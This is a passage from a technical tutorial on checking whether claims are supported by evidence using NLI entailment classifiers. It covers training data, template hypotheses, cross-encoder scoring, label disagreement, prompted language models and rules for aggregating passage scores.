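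A checker seems to learn the errors it sees in training, whether or not rules produced them. The paraphrases came from a neural model and did no better, and the checkers trained on human labels did badly when they moved from XSum to CNN/DailyMail. Partly for this reason, later checkers such as MiniCheck train on examples that a language model writes.

### When the rule gets the label wrong

A rule determines how a sentence changes, but its label rests on an assumption about how that change affects the sentence's relation to the evidence. The number swap is the only one of FactCC's error rules that can change Claim A, because the claim contains no named entity, pronoun or auxiliary verb. If the swap replaces 60 with 40, the new claim goes beyond the evidence, so the label "inconsistent" is right. Replacing 60 with 70 produces the same label, even though a typical reader would still infer the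 claim from the evidence. None of the error rules turns Claim A into Claim C. Random deletion could do so by removing "over 60", and the label would stay "consistent".

*PlainQAFact* (2025) gives a language model similar rules for damaging sentences from biomedical papers. One rule replaces a word with a more general term, such as "dog" with "animal". This is the only kind of rule discussed here that is meant to make pairs like Claim C, but its effect depends on the sentence. "The vet treated a dog" does support "the vet treated an animal", while "the vaccine protects dogs" doesn't support "the vaccine protects animals".

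A second model can filter out some of the bad labels. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) builds a Hebrew NLI dataset by editing entailed sentences with rules and keeping a result only if a language model labels it grammatical and contradictory to the premise. The rules produced a usable contradiction for 40% of the entailed sentences. A different language model agreed with 89% of a sample of 2,000. Still, one published example looks doubtful. The premise gives an inflation rate of 66% for 1952, and the "contradiction" gives the same rate for 1949. The quoted premise doesn't rule that out, so by the definitions used here it neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

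Rules can also leave clues to the label in the sentences they edit. Keinan and Tsarfaty trained a classifier to separate contradictions from entailments using the hypothesis alone. It scored 0.98 on contradictions made by negating the verb and 0.96 on those made by changing a modal verb, where guessing would score 0.50. A model trained on such pairs can learn that "not" means "contradiction" without using the evidence. Keinan and Tsarfaty dropped these two rules and four others, but kept the rule that swaps one person for another, for which the classifier scored only 0.52.

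### Learning to fill slots from template-made text

Researchers can use rules to generate the evidence as well as the claim. For CondRelBench, Anuyah and colleagues generated 3,000 paragraphs from templates, with equal numbers of each sentence structure and each type of condition. Four linguists then rewrote the paragraphs to sound more natural. The team also annotated paragraphs from 200 biomedical papers in PubMed and 695 posts from Reddit. The task was to extract every scoped tuple $(E_1, R, E_2 \mid C)$ from a text.

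FLAN-T5, a fairly small text-to-text model, was trained on some of the template paragraphs and recovered 98% of the full tuples in others, counting partial matches. After the same training, it recovered under 6% of the tuples in the PubMed text and none in the Reddit posts. It recovered 34% on PubMed when trained on PubMed, and 13% on Reddit when trained on Reddit.

Extraction of the condition suffered most. On PubMed, the template-trained FLAN-T5 found the first argument of the relation 49% of the time but the condition only 14% of the time, compared with 51% for the PubMed-trained version. A checker that compared slots would therefore usually be missing the condition, which is the only slot that separates Claims A, B and C.

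Other models did not follow the same pattern. These are the shares of full tuples that each one recovered from the PubMed text.

| Model | Prompt only | Trained on template paragraphs | Trained on PubMed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | not tested | 5.6% | 34.4% |
| SpanBERT | not tested | 0.0% | 28.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.4% | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.6% | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.6% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

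For Qwen2.5-32B, the template paragraphs were nearly as useful as real biomedical text, and Llama-3.3-70B did best without training. The collapse is clearest in the two small models, which had to learn the whole task from the examples.

The experiment shows that a model can score almost perfectly on template-made text and fail almost completely on natural text, but not how much of the failure comes from the templates. The PubMed paragraphs also differ from the training text in subject and vocabulary, and Anuyah and colleagues did not test a model trained on natural text from a third field. A FLAN-T5 trained on Reddit posts, for example, might have done just as badly on prostate cancer genomics.

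Extraction also differs from verification because an extractor has to decide which relations in a paragraph are worth reporting and find the words for every slot, while a verifier is given the claim. Anuyah and colleagues tested verification too, using altered versions of each claim. SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text, was trained only on the template-made set and scored a macro-F1 of 0.99 on that set, 0.93 on PubMed and 0.59 on Reddit. Training on PubMed claims raised the PubMed score only to 0.97. Template training therefore carried over to biomedical text far better for verification than for extraction. Some of that difference may be due to the test, since the altered claims for all three sources came from the same prompt and the same four kinds of alteration. Training on extraction did not improve verification. Adding tuples to the training data lowered SciBERT's PubMed score from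 0.93 to 0.91 and Phi-4-mini's from 0.76 to 0.21.

### Changing one thing at a time

Templates are more dependable for testing than for training. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of automatic measures of factuality, inserts one type of error at a time into correct summaries: a wrong entity from the same article, an entity from elsewhere, a wrong pronoun or a negated verb. If a measure's score drops for wrong entities but not for negated verbs, researchers can tell that it misses negation errors. Naturally occurring errors are rarely this easy to isolate, because a bad summary tends to differ from a good one in several ways at once.

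The blood-pressure claims work the same way. In "The drug lowered blood pressure in ___", one can fill the gap with "adults over 60", "younger adults" or "adults" and change nothing else. A checker that accepts all three must be ignoring the population. CondRelBench's altered claims apply this idea to thousands of relations, and HANS, a well-known test set, uses templates to test whether NLI models merely match words.

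Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether fourteen language models could tell correct XSum summaries from versions altered by FactCC's rules. Their accuracy was between 85% and 100% for every type of error, even for models with little more than a billion parameters. These swaps are therefore easy to detect, and the results from Goyal and Durrett suggest that a checker that catches them may still miss most of the errors real summarizers make.

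### Turning a label into a hypothesis

An entailment classifier needs a full sentence as its hypothesis, but many tasks supply only a label, such as "positive" or "politics". *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023) describes the usual solution. A template turns each label $k$ into a sentence $h_k$, such as "This app review text expresses positive sentiment". The classifier scores the text against every such sentence, and the label with the highest entailment probability wins:

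$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{text}, h_k)$$

This needs no training examples for the new task. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classification without task-specific training, found an almost linear relationship between how well NLI-based classifiers performed at NLI and how well they sorted texts this way.

The wording of the template matters because the classifier judges the whole hypothesis, not just the label inside it, so changing the verb can change what the evidence has to show. "This text is about blood pressure in younger adults" is true of the evidence sentence, although Claim B is false. "This text says that the drug prevented strokes" is false of it, because the text doesn't mention strokes. Read literally, adding "This text says that" therefore moves Claim D from neutral to contradiction, and the label no longer separates evidence that doesn't address a claim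 from evidence that conflicts with it. A classifier may not follow the literal meaning, and its score then depends on how similar sentences looked in its training data.

*Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024) measured how template wording affects the detection of hate speech and similar content. Changing the verb in the template raised or lowered the average F1 score by about 20 points. No single template was best for all four NLI models tested; three different templates were each best for at least one model. The datasets labeled harmless posts "neither", which doesn't describe any content for the classifier to detect, and the label "neutral speech" worked much better.

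Ideally, a classifier would give the same answer to two hypotheses with the same meaning. *Political DEBATE* (2024), which trained classifiers for political text, varied the wording of hypotheses during training to encourage this. GPT-4o wrote three rewordings of each hypothesis, the researchers removed the poor ones, and each document got one version at random. Further word substitutions brought the total to 2,834 different hypotheses.

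A claim is already a sentence, so a claim checker can usually avoid the problem by not using a template. Chausson and Ross describe methods that test directly whether a social media post entails a claim from a prepared list. If a checker does use a template, its developers should choose the wording on separate data and then keep it fixed, since trying several templates on the test set and reporting the best result would inflate the score.

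## How an entailment classifier scores one passage against one claim

An entailment classifier is usually a cross-encoder, a neural network that receives the evidence and the claim as one input and returns a probability for each of the three NLI labels. This design follows the method that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described for any task with two texts. A common choice of model is DeBERTa-v3, which He, Gao and Chen (2021) introduced in *DeBERTaV3*.

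### From two texts to three numbers

The evidence sentence and a claim go through the network in four steps.

1. Software joins the texts into one sequence: a start marker, the evidence, a separator, the claim and another separator.
2. It splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries and DeBERTa-v3's has 128,000. Each token becomes a vector, which in the base-sized models is a list of 768 numbers.
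3. The vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens in both texts.
4. An output layer turns the final vector at the start marker into three numbers called logits, one per label.

In the standard form of attention, the weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

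where learned matrices compute the vectors $q$ and $k$ from the token vectors, and $d$ is their length. The sum over $m$ covers the evidence and the claim together, so a word in the claim can draw directly on any word in the evidence. DeBERTa-v3 also keeps separate vectors for what a word is and where it stands, and its attention weights depend on both the words and the distance between them.

This is how the network can separate Claims A and B, which a word-overlap rule would score the same. For "younger" in Claim B, the network can use the vector for "younger" in the evidence, which already includes information from the nearby "no effect". For "over 60" in Claim A, it can use "over 60" in the other half of the evidence sentence, where the phrase is linked to "lowered". The network also receives each word's position, so unlike a bag-of-words model, it can distinguish the evidence sentence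 from one that reports the opposite result in the same words.

A network that compresses each text into a vector separately has a harder task, because its summary of the evidence can't depend on which group of patients the claim is about. Williams and colleagues tested both designs on MultiNLI before BERT existed. A network that encoded the sentences separately classified 66.9% of pairs correctly, and one that also compared their words with each other classified 72.3% correctly, though the two networks differed in other ways. Reading the texts together makes the distinction possible, but the network also needs suitable training examples, as BERT's results on PAWS showed.

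Much of what the network learns about language comes from pretraining on ordinary text, before it is trained on any NLI pairs. BERT learns by filling in hidden words. For DeBERTa-v3, a second network replaces some words in a text, and the main network learns to identify the replacements. He et al. found that, with the pretraining text held fixed, this change raised accuracy on MultiNLI from 86.3% to 88.8%, and a better way of sharing word vectors between the two networks raised it to 89.3%. With more text and longer training, the base model reached 90.6%.

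### Logits, softmax and loss

If $h$ is the final vector at the start marker, the logits are $z = Wh + b$. For three labels and a vector of 768 numbers, $W$ holds 2,304 weights, compared with about 110 million in the rest of BERT's base model. Some versions put an extra layer before this step, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) does. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

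$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the logits for Claim A are 3.5 for entailment, 1.0 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. To convert them to probabilities, the classifier takes their exponentials, which are 33.12, 2.72 and 0.37, and divides each by their sum, 36.20. The resulting probabilities are 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01. Only the differences between the logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three logits would give the same result.

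During training, the network sees pairs with known labels. The cross-entropy loss for a pair with the correct label $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

The loss for Claim A is 0.09 if its label is entailment, but would be 4.59 if the label were contradiction. Training changes the weights in every layer, not just $W$, to reduce the average loss. This training takes little computing compared with pretraining. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips for any of their tasks.

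### What the probabilities mean

An entailment probability measures how strongly the network favors the entailment label over the other two, based on the labels in its training data. A probability of 0.48 does not mean that the evidence backs 48% of the claim, or that the claim has a 48% chance of being true. A claim that is half supported and half unsupported can correctly get an entailment probability near zero.

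A checker still has to turn three probabilities into a score or a decision. Three methods are common. The first uses the entailment probability and passes the claim if it is above a threshold such as 0.5. The second subtracts the contradiction probability:

$$s = p_{\text{entailment}} - p_{\text{contradiction}}$$

The third takes the label with the highest probability. With invented logits, the four claims might score as follows.

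| Claim | Logits (E, N, C) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment minus contradiction | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adults over 60 | 3.5, 1.0, −1.0 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.90 | entailment |
| B: younger adults | −1.0, 0.5, 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | −0.89 | contradiction |
| C: adults | 1.5, 1.3, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.36 | entailment |
| D: strokes | −1.0, 3.0, −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.01 | neutral |

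The entailment probability is enough for a two-way test. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, uses one that counts supported FEVER claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. But B and D have the same entailment probability, so this score can't rank a contradicted claim below one that the evidence never mentions. Subtracting the contradiction probability fixes that but creates another tie. A pair with probabilities of 0.5 for entailment and 0.5 for contradiction would score 0, about the same as Claim D, although the network assigns nearly all the probability to neutral for D and none to neutral for the other pair.

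Using only the top label keeps the three categories distinct but discards how much more probable that label was than the others. With three labels, the top one can have a probability as low as 0.34. Claim C passes because entailment is its most probable label, but a threshold of 0.5 on the entailment probability would reject it. Developers can also adjust a threshold to balance the two kinds of error, since raising it lowers the false-verification rate but rejects more supported claims.

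### The evidence goes first

The order of the inputs matters because entailment runs in one direction. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, note that an entailed hypothesis is usually more general than its premise.

The evidence does not entail claim C, even though "adults" is more general than "adults over 60", because "in adults" can be read as "in all adults". *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) describes how words such as "no" and "every" reverse the direction of entailment. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark" and not "No animals bark". Similarly, "all adults" is a stronger claim than "all adults over 60", so the inference goes from the wider group to the narrower one.

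Swapping the inputs therefore tests whether the claim supports the evidence. Suppose the evidence were only "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60." This sentence follows from Claim C, so a checker with its inputs reversed would pass Claim C, an overgeneral claim that it should catch. With the original evidence sentence, the reversed checker would also reject Claim A. Running the test both ways can help to spot evidence that is narrower than a claim, but only the score with the evidence as the premise measures support.

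### Long evidence

A cross-encoder accepts a limited number of tokens. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the ModernBERT encoder, puts the limit at 512 for most existing encoders. A claim of 15 tokens and the three markers would leave 494 for the evidence, or very roughly a page of text. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) attributes the limit to the memory that attention uses. Full attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so an input 16 times as long needs 256 times as many weights.

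If the input is too long, the software commonly cuts off the end of the evidence. The classifier then returns normal-looking probabilities for what remains. If the blood-pressure sentence were cut just after "adults over 60", the evidence would no longer contradict Claim B. A cut two words earlier would leave "In the trial the drug lowered blood pressure in adults", which would appear to support Claim C.

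Many checkers avoid truncation by splitting the evidence into passages and combining the scores. ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, partly by having some layers attend only to nearby words. But a network that accepts a long document won't necessarily score it accurately. The average premise has 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MultiNLI, so a classifier trained on those sets has had little training in finding one relevant sentence among hundreds.

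### Where the training pairs come from

Four datasets supply most of the training pairs for general-purpose entailment classifiers.

| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Source of the training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | a photo caption | a crowd worker's new sentence | the label the worker was told to write for |
| MultiNLI | a sentence from speech or writing | a crowd worker's new sentence | the label the worker was told to write for |
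| FEVER-NLI | sentences retrieved from Wikipedia | an original or altered Wikipedia claim | a separate annotator's verdict |
| ANLI | a passage of several sentences | a sentence written to fool a model | the requested label, with other people checking the successful attempts |

Most training labels in SNLI are the ones the writers intended. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs. The majority disagreed with the writer on 6.8% of them, and another 2% had no majority. If the unchecked pairs are similar, about one training label in eleven would lack majority support.

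MultiNLI covers ten genres but includes only five in its training set, so researchers can test a model on unfamiliar kinds of text. The best network that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on familiar genres and 72.1% on new ones. The same network scored only 60.7% on the caption pairs in SNLI, which was collected separately, compared with 86.7% when trained on SNLI.

FEVER-NLI turns FEVER's claims into premise-hypothesis pairs. Its evidence comes from the retrieval system in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018), so even a "not enough information" claim has a premise, which should be on a related subject. The claims are also closer to those a checker will receive. Thorne and colleagues had annotators alter each claim in six ways, including making it more general or more specific, which can produce pairs like the evidence and Claim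 C. The labels are unevenly distributed, unlike SNLI's, with 55% of FEVER's training claims labeled as supported.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset to be hard. They gave each worker a passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis that a trained model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model got a hypothesis wrong, at least two other people checked the label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs and repeated the process. Three rounds produced 162,865 training pairs.

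One passage describes melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model labeled this "entailment" when the correct label is "contradiction". Like Claim C, the hypothesis extends something true to a case that the evidence excludes.

RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 31.1% on ANLI's test set after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, slightly worse than guessing. Adding FEVER-NLI to the training data raised the score to 32.8%, and adding ANLI's own training pairs raised it to 53.7%. Its MultiNLI score stayed at about 91% throughout. The low scores overstate the weakness of such models, because the test set consists only of pairs that BERT or RoBERTa had already misclassified. But they show that a model can score well on MultiNLI and still have large gaps.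 Accidental clues to the label in these datasets can also lead to good scores that hide such gaps.

### When people disagree about the label

Training and testing normally assume that each pair has one correct label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested that assumption with a dataset called ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Workers first had to pass a test on easy pairs. After that, about one question in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked workers whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

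The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The relabeled pairs were a small part of the original development sets, so the changes affected about 4% and 5% of those sets. In one case, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. A checker that had learned the old label would pass a claim that nearly all of the new annotators thought went beyond the evidence.

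Collecting more votes did not settle every case. For example, people split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

A classifier's probabilities are a poor guide to how annotators split on a label. Nie and colleagues compared the two using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. On the MultiNLI pairs, the votes of two separate groups of 100 people were about 0.07 apart. All nine models tested were at least 0.305 from the human votes, and giving each label a probability of one third came slightly closer, at 0.302. This is unsurprising because training with cross-entropy on a single label pushes the network towards certainty even when the annotators were divided.

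Accuracy also fell as annotators agreed less, from around 90% on the pairs where they agreed most to around 50% where they agreed least. Some of a classifier's errors on standard tests are therefore cases where it differed from a narrow majority, and another set of annotators might have chosen a different label.

The wording of a pair is a poor guide to whether people will disagree about it. Choi tagged the ChaosNLI pairs for negations, quantifiers such as "most" and "all", and related features, and found that these features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators themselves. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the annotators of another NLI dataset differed in how often they chose each label, which suggests that some people consistently require stronger evidence than others before they choose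 entailment.

Test sets for claim checking should have several labels per claim, with accuracy reported separately for clear and disputed cases. With only one gold label per claim, an error on the headphones pair counts as much as an error on Claim B.

### Prompting a language model for the same labels

A generative language model can do the same task without special training. The prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis, a definition of each label and an instruction to answer in one word. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, used such a prompt to test 13 models on the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on all pairs and on pairs where the most common label got at least a given share of the 100 votes.

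| Model | All 1,599 pairs | At least 70% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.0% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 72.6% | 90.2% | 93.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3% | 88.3% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.0% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 70.2% |

The pattern Nie and colleagues found in 2020 still appears. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the percentages in the last column are consistent with a group of only 57 pairs. The scores on all pairs also have a ceiling well below 100%. When Nie and colleagues asked a second group of 100 people about a sample of the MultiNLI pairs, the majority answer matched the first group's on only 86% of them.

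In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) compared prompted models with RoBERTa classifiers trained for the task. They used MultiNLI, ANLI and RTE, a two-label test drawn from the early entailment challenges.

| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 87.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
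| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% |

On MultiNLI, the best prompted models score about the same as RoBERTa and slightly below the 90.6% that He and colleagues reported for DeBERTa-v3. This gap used to be larger. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a trained DeBERTa model beat Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model, by 10 points, even though Gemma had examples in its prompt. On ANLI, Qwen3.8 leads RoBERTa by 19 points, but the comparison puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage because workers wrote most of ANLI's test pairs to fool RoBERTa models.

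The language models may have seen these public tests in pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this for the OLMo family because its pretraining data is public. They found many of ANLI's Wikipedia passages in that data, but only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses in either MultiNLI or ANLI.

Grok 4.7 did worse on MultiNLI than on ANLI, although ANLI is meant to be harder. It answered only 400 questions per test, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap may be because MultiNLI's labels reflect how crowd workers distinguished "might be correct" from "definitely correct". A trained classifier is trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of that distinction, while a prompted model has only the definitions in its prompt.

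Prompted models can also lean towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of the MultiNLI pairs, although each label is correct for about a third of them. If the model reveals the log-probability of each answer word, developers can correct for a constant preference. They subtract the average score for that label over all $n$ pairs:

$$s'_k(x) = s_k(x) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_k(x_i)$$

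They then pick the label with the highest corrected score. Applying a softmax to the log-probabilities of the three answer words also gives an entailment probability. Grok 4.7 returned no log-probabilities, so a checker built on it could use only the top label.

A trained classifier can score well on familiar data and still do poorly on other data. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) found that training language models on NLI pairs raised their accuracy on similar pairs but lowered it considerably on other NLI datasets. Recent generative models were still much more robust than encoders to changes in the data.

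## From passage scores to a verdict on the claim

An entailment classifier scores one premise against one hypothesis, but an answer from a language model may contain dozens of claims, and its source may run to hundreds of sentences. Using the whole source as the premise and the whole answer as the hypothesis can miss an unsupported claim. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence text and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. The classifier put the probability that the full text entailed the full summary at 0.91. When the last summary sentence was paired with each source sentence in turn, the probability never rose above 0.04.

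The short premises in NLI training data probably explain the error. Laban and colleagues tested this on six collections of machine-written news summaries by cutting the texts into pieces of different sizes. These are the balanced accuracies of two classifiers, one of which was also trained on VitaminC, the dataset that pairs claims with closely similar evidence.

| Article cut into | Summary cut into | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
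|---|---|---|---|
| not cut | not cut | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| not cut | sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| paragraphs | sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| pairs of sentences | sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| sentences | sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| sentences | not cut | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both texts into sentences raised the first classifier's score by 14 points but did not improve the second's, so the value of splitting depends on the classifier. Both did badly in the last row, where the pieces of the article were smaller than the text they had to support, and a single sentence rarely entails a whole summary.

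A checker that splits its texts works in four steps.

1. **Split the answer into claims**, usually by prompting a language model.
2. **Split the source into passages**, or search it for the few most relevant ones.
3. **Score every pair** of passage and claim.
4. **Aggregate.** Combine the scores for each claim into a verdict and, if the answer needs a single score, combine the claims too.

Checking each of 10 claims in an answer against each of 30 sentences in a source takes 300 runs of the classifier. On one graphics card, the SummaC checkers processed about 430 articles a minute, compared with 6,200 for a classifier that took each article whole.

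### Rules for combining passages

The usual rule keeps the best passage. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails claim $j$, the score for the claim is $\max_i E_{ij}$. The simpler SummaC checker then averages over the $N$ sentences of the summary:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

For the summary with the unsupported last sentence, the scores form this matrix:

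| | Source sentence 1 | Source sentence 2 | Source sentence 3 | Source sentence 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The mean of the highest scores is 0.67. The low third score identifies the bad sentence, but the mean can hide it. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would have a mean of 0.89. A checker that must catch every unsupported claim should use the lowest score instead of the mean.

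Taking the maximum is also risky with long sources, because one mistaken score is enough to pass a claim. If a classifier wrongly finds entailment in 2% of unrelated pairs, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake over 33 sentences is $1 - 0.98^{33}$, or 49%. Laban and colleagues' second checker reduces this risk by using all the scores for a summary sentence. It sorts them into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin from 10,000 of FactCC's rule-made examples. Average balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.4%.

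Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, score claims instead of summary sentences and subtract the contradiction probability. For a claim $c$ and a source $D$ made up of sentences $s$:

$$\text{score}(D, c) = \max_{s \in D} \left( p_{\text{ent}}(s, c) - p_{\text{con}}(s, c) \right)$$

The score for a summary is the mean over its claims. Two additions deal with sentences that make little sense alone. One replaces expressions such as "the 24-years-old player" with the name they stand for. The other tries five-sentence passages and the whole document as premises for claims that still score below 0.8. On summaries from recent systems, balanced accuracy was 55.9% with plain sentence pairs. Splitting the summary into claims added 2.9 points, replacing the expressions added 2.7, and the longer premises added 10.1. The test doesn't separate the five-sentence passages from the whole document,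 so it doesn't show which of them helped.

Scirè and colleagues subtract the contradiction probability to penalise claims that conflict with anything in the source, but taking the maximum across sentence scores largely cancels the penalty. If one sentence contradicts a claim and another is unrelated to it, the first scores about −0.9 and the second about 0, so the maximum is about 0.

Other rules count every passage. Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*, took a majority vote over the labels for five retrieved sentences. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* uses a relevance-weighted sum. If $R_i$ is the relevance that the search assigned to sentence $i$, and $e_i$ and $c_i$ are that sentence's entailment and contradiction probabilities, then

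$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{\sum_i R_i e_i}{\sum_i R_i (e_i + c_i)}$$

and $P_{\text{con}} = 1 - P_{\text{ent}}$. The neutral probabilities are missing on purpose. With one strongly supporting sentence and four unrelated ones, they would outweigh the support, as happens in a majority vote.

The invented blood-pressure claims show how much the rule matters. Suppose the search returns five passages for each claim. For Claim A, one passage has probabilities of 0.91 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. For Claim B, one passage has probabilities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.91. The other four passages for each claim are unrelated to it and have probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. All the passages have the same relevance score, and every threshold is about 0.5.

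| Rule | A (supports) | B (conflicts) | D (silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entailment | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest entailment minus contradiction | 0.90 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Majority vote | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| Highest entailment against highest contradiction | support | contradict | not enough evidence |
| Weighted sums without neutral | support (0.88) | contradict (0.91) | contradict (0.60) |

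The classifier scores every pair correctly, but only one rule gives the right verdict on all three claims. That rule finds the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score separately, and returns a verdict only if the larger one passes the threshold.

### Weighing passages that disagree

None of these rules has a principled way to handle a claim that one source supports and another contradicts. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a probability problem. Each claim and passage is either true or false. A claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and a passage from a trusted source starts with 0.99. When the relation model finds with probability $p$ that a passage entails or contradicts a claim, FactReasoner assigns a weight to each combination of true and false for the two.

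| Passage | Claim | Weight if the passage entails | Weight if it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $p$ | $1 - p$ |
| true | false | $1 - p$ | $p$ |
| false | true | $p$ | $p$ |
| false | false | $p$ | $p$ |

A false passage gives the same weight whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't affect the claim's probability. The value of each case is the product of its weights and starting probabilities. The probability of the claim is the sum of these values over the cases in which the claim is true, divided by the sum over all cases.

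In Marinescu and colleagues' example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with 0.9. The total weight for a true claim is

$$0.5 \times (0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.8) \times (0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.0432$$

and for a false claim it is

$$0.5 \times (0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8) \times (0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.9) = 0.0927$$

The claim's probability is therefore 0.0432 / 0.1359, or 0.32. Under a rule that kept only the highest entailment score, the claim would have passed with 0.8. If a third passage contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 0.59, even though the third passage has no direct relation to the claim. Neutral pairs add no weights, so a claim with only unrelated passages stays at 0.5, which FactReasoner reports as undecided.

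The model treats passages as independent evidence. One passage that entails a claim with probability 0.8 raises the claim's probability to 0.8, and a second such passage raises it to 0.94. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but two web pages that reword the same mistaken report would still count as two pieces of evidence.

Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels and passages from Wikipedia. They compared a BERT-type NLI classifier with Llama 3.1 70B as the relation model, checking each claim first against only the passages found for it and then against all the passages found for the biography.

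| Relation model | Passages per claim | F1 | Claims supported | Claims contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | its own | 0.66 | 12 | 5 |
| NLI classifier | all | 0.53 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | its own | 0.70 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | all | 0.83 | 19 | 2 |

The last two columns are averages per biography, and human annotators found about 20 supported claims in each biography. The extra passages helped Llama find support that the search had retrieved for a different claim. With the classifier, they mainly produced contradictions, most of them presumably false. Careful probability theory doesn't correct bad pair scores, and scoring more pairs produces more bad scores. Adding the relations between passages made no difference, because most of those relations were equivalences.

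The method also requires many more prompts than one that uses a single prompt per claim. With 31 claims and three passages for each, checking every claim against every passage takes up to 2,883 prompts instead of 31.

### How silence became support

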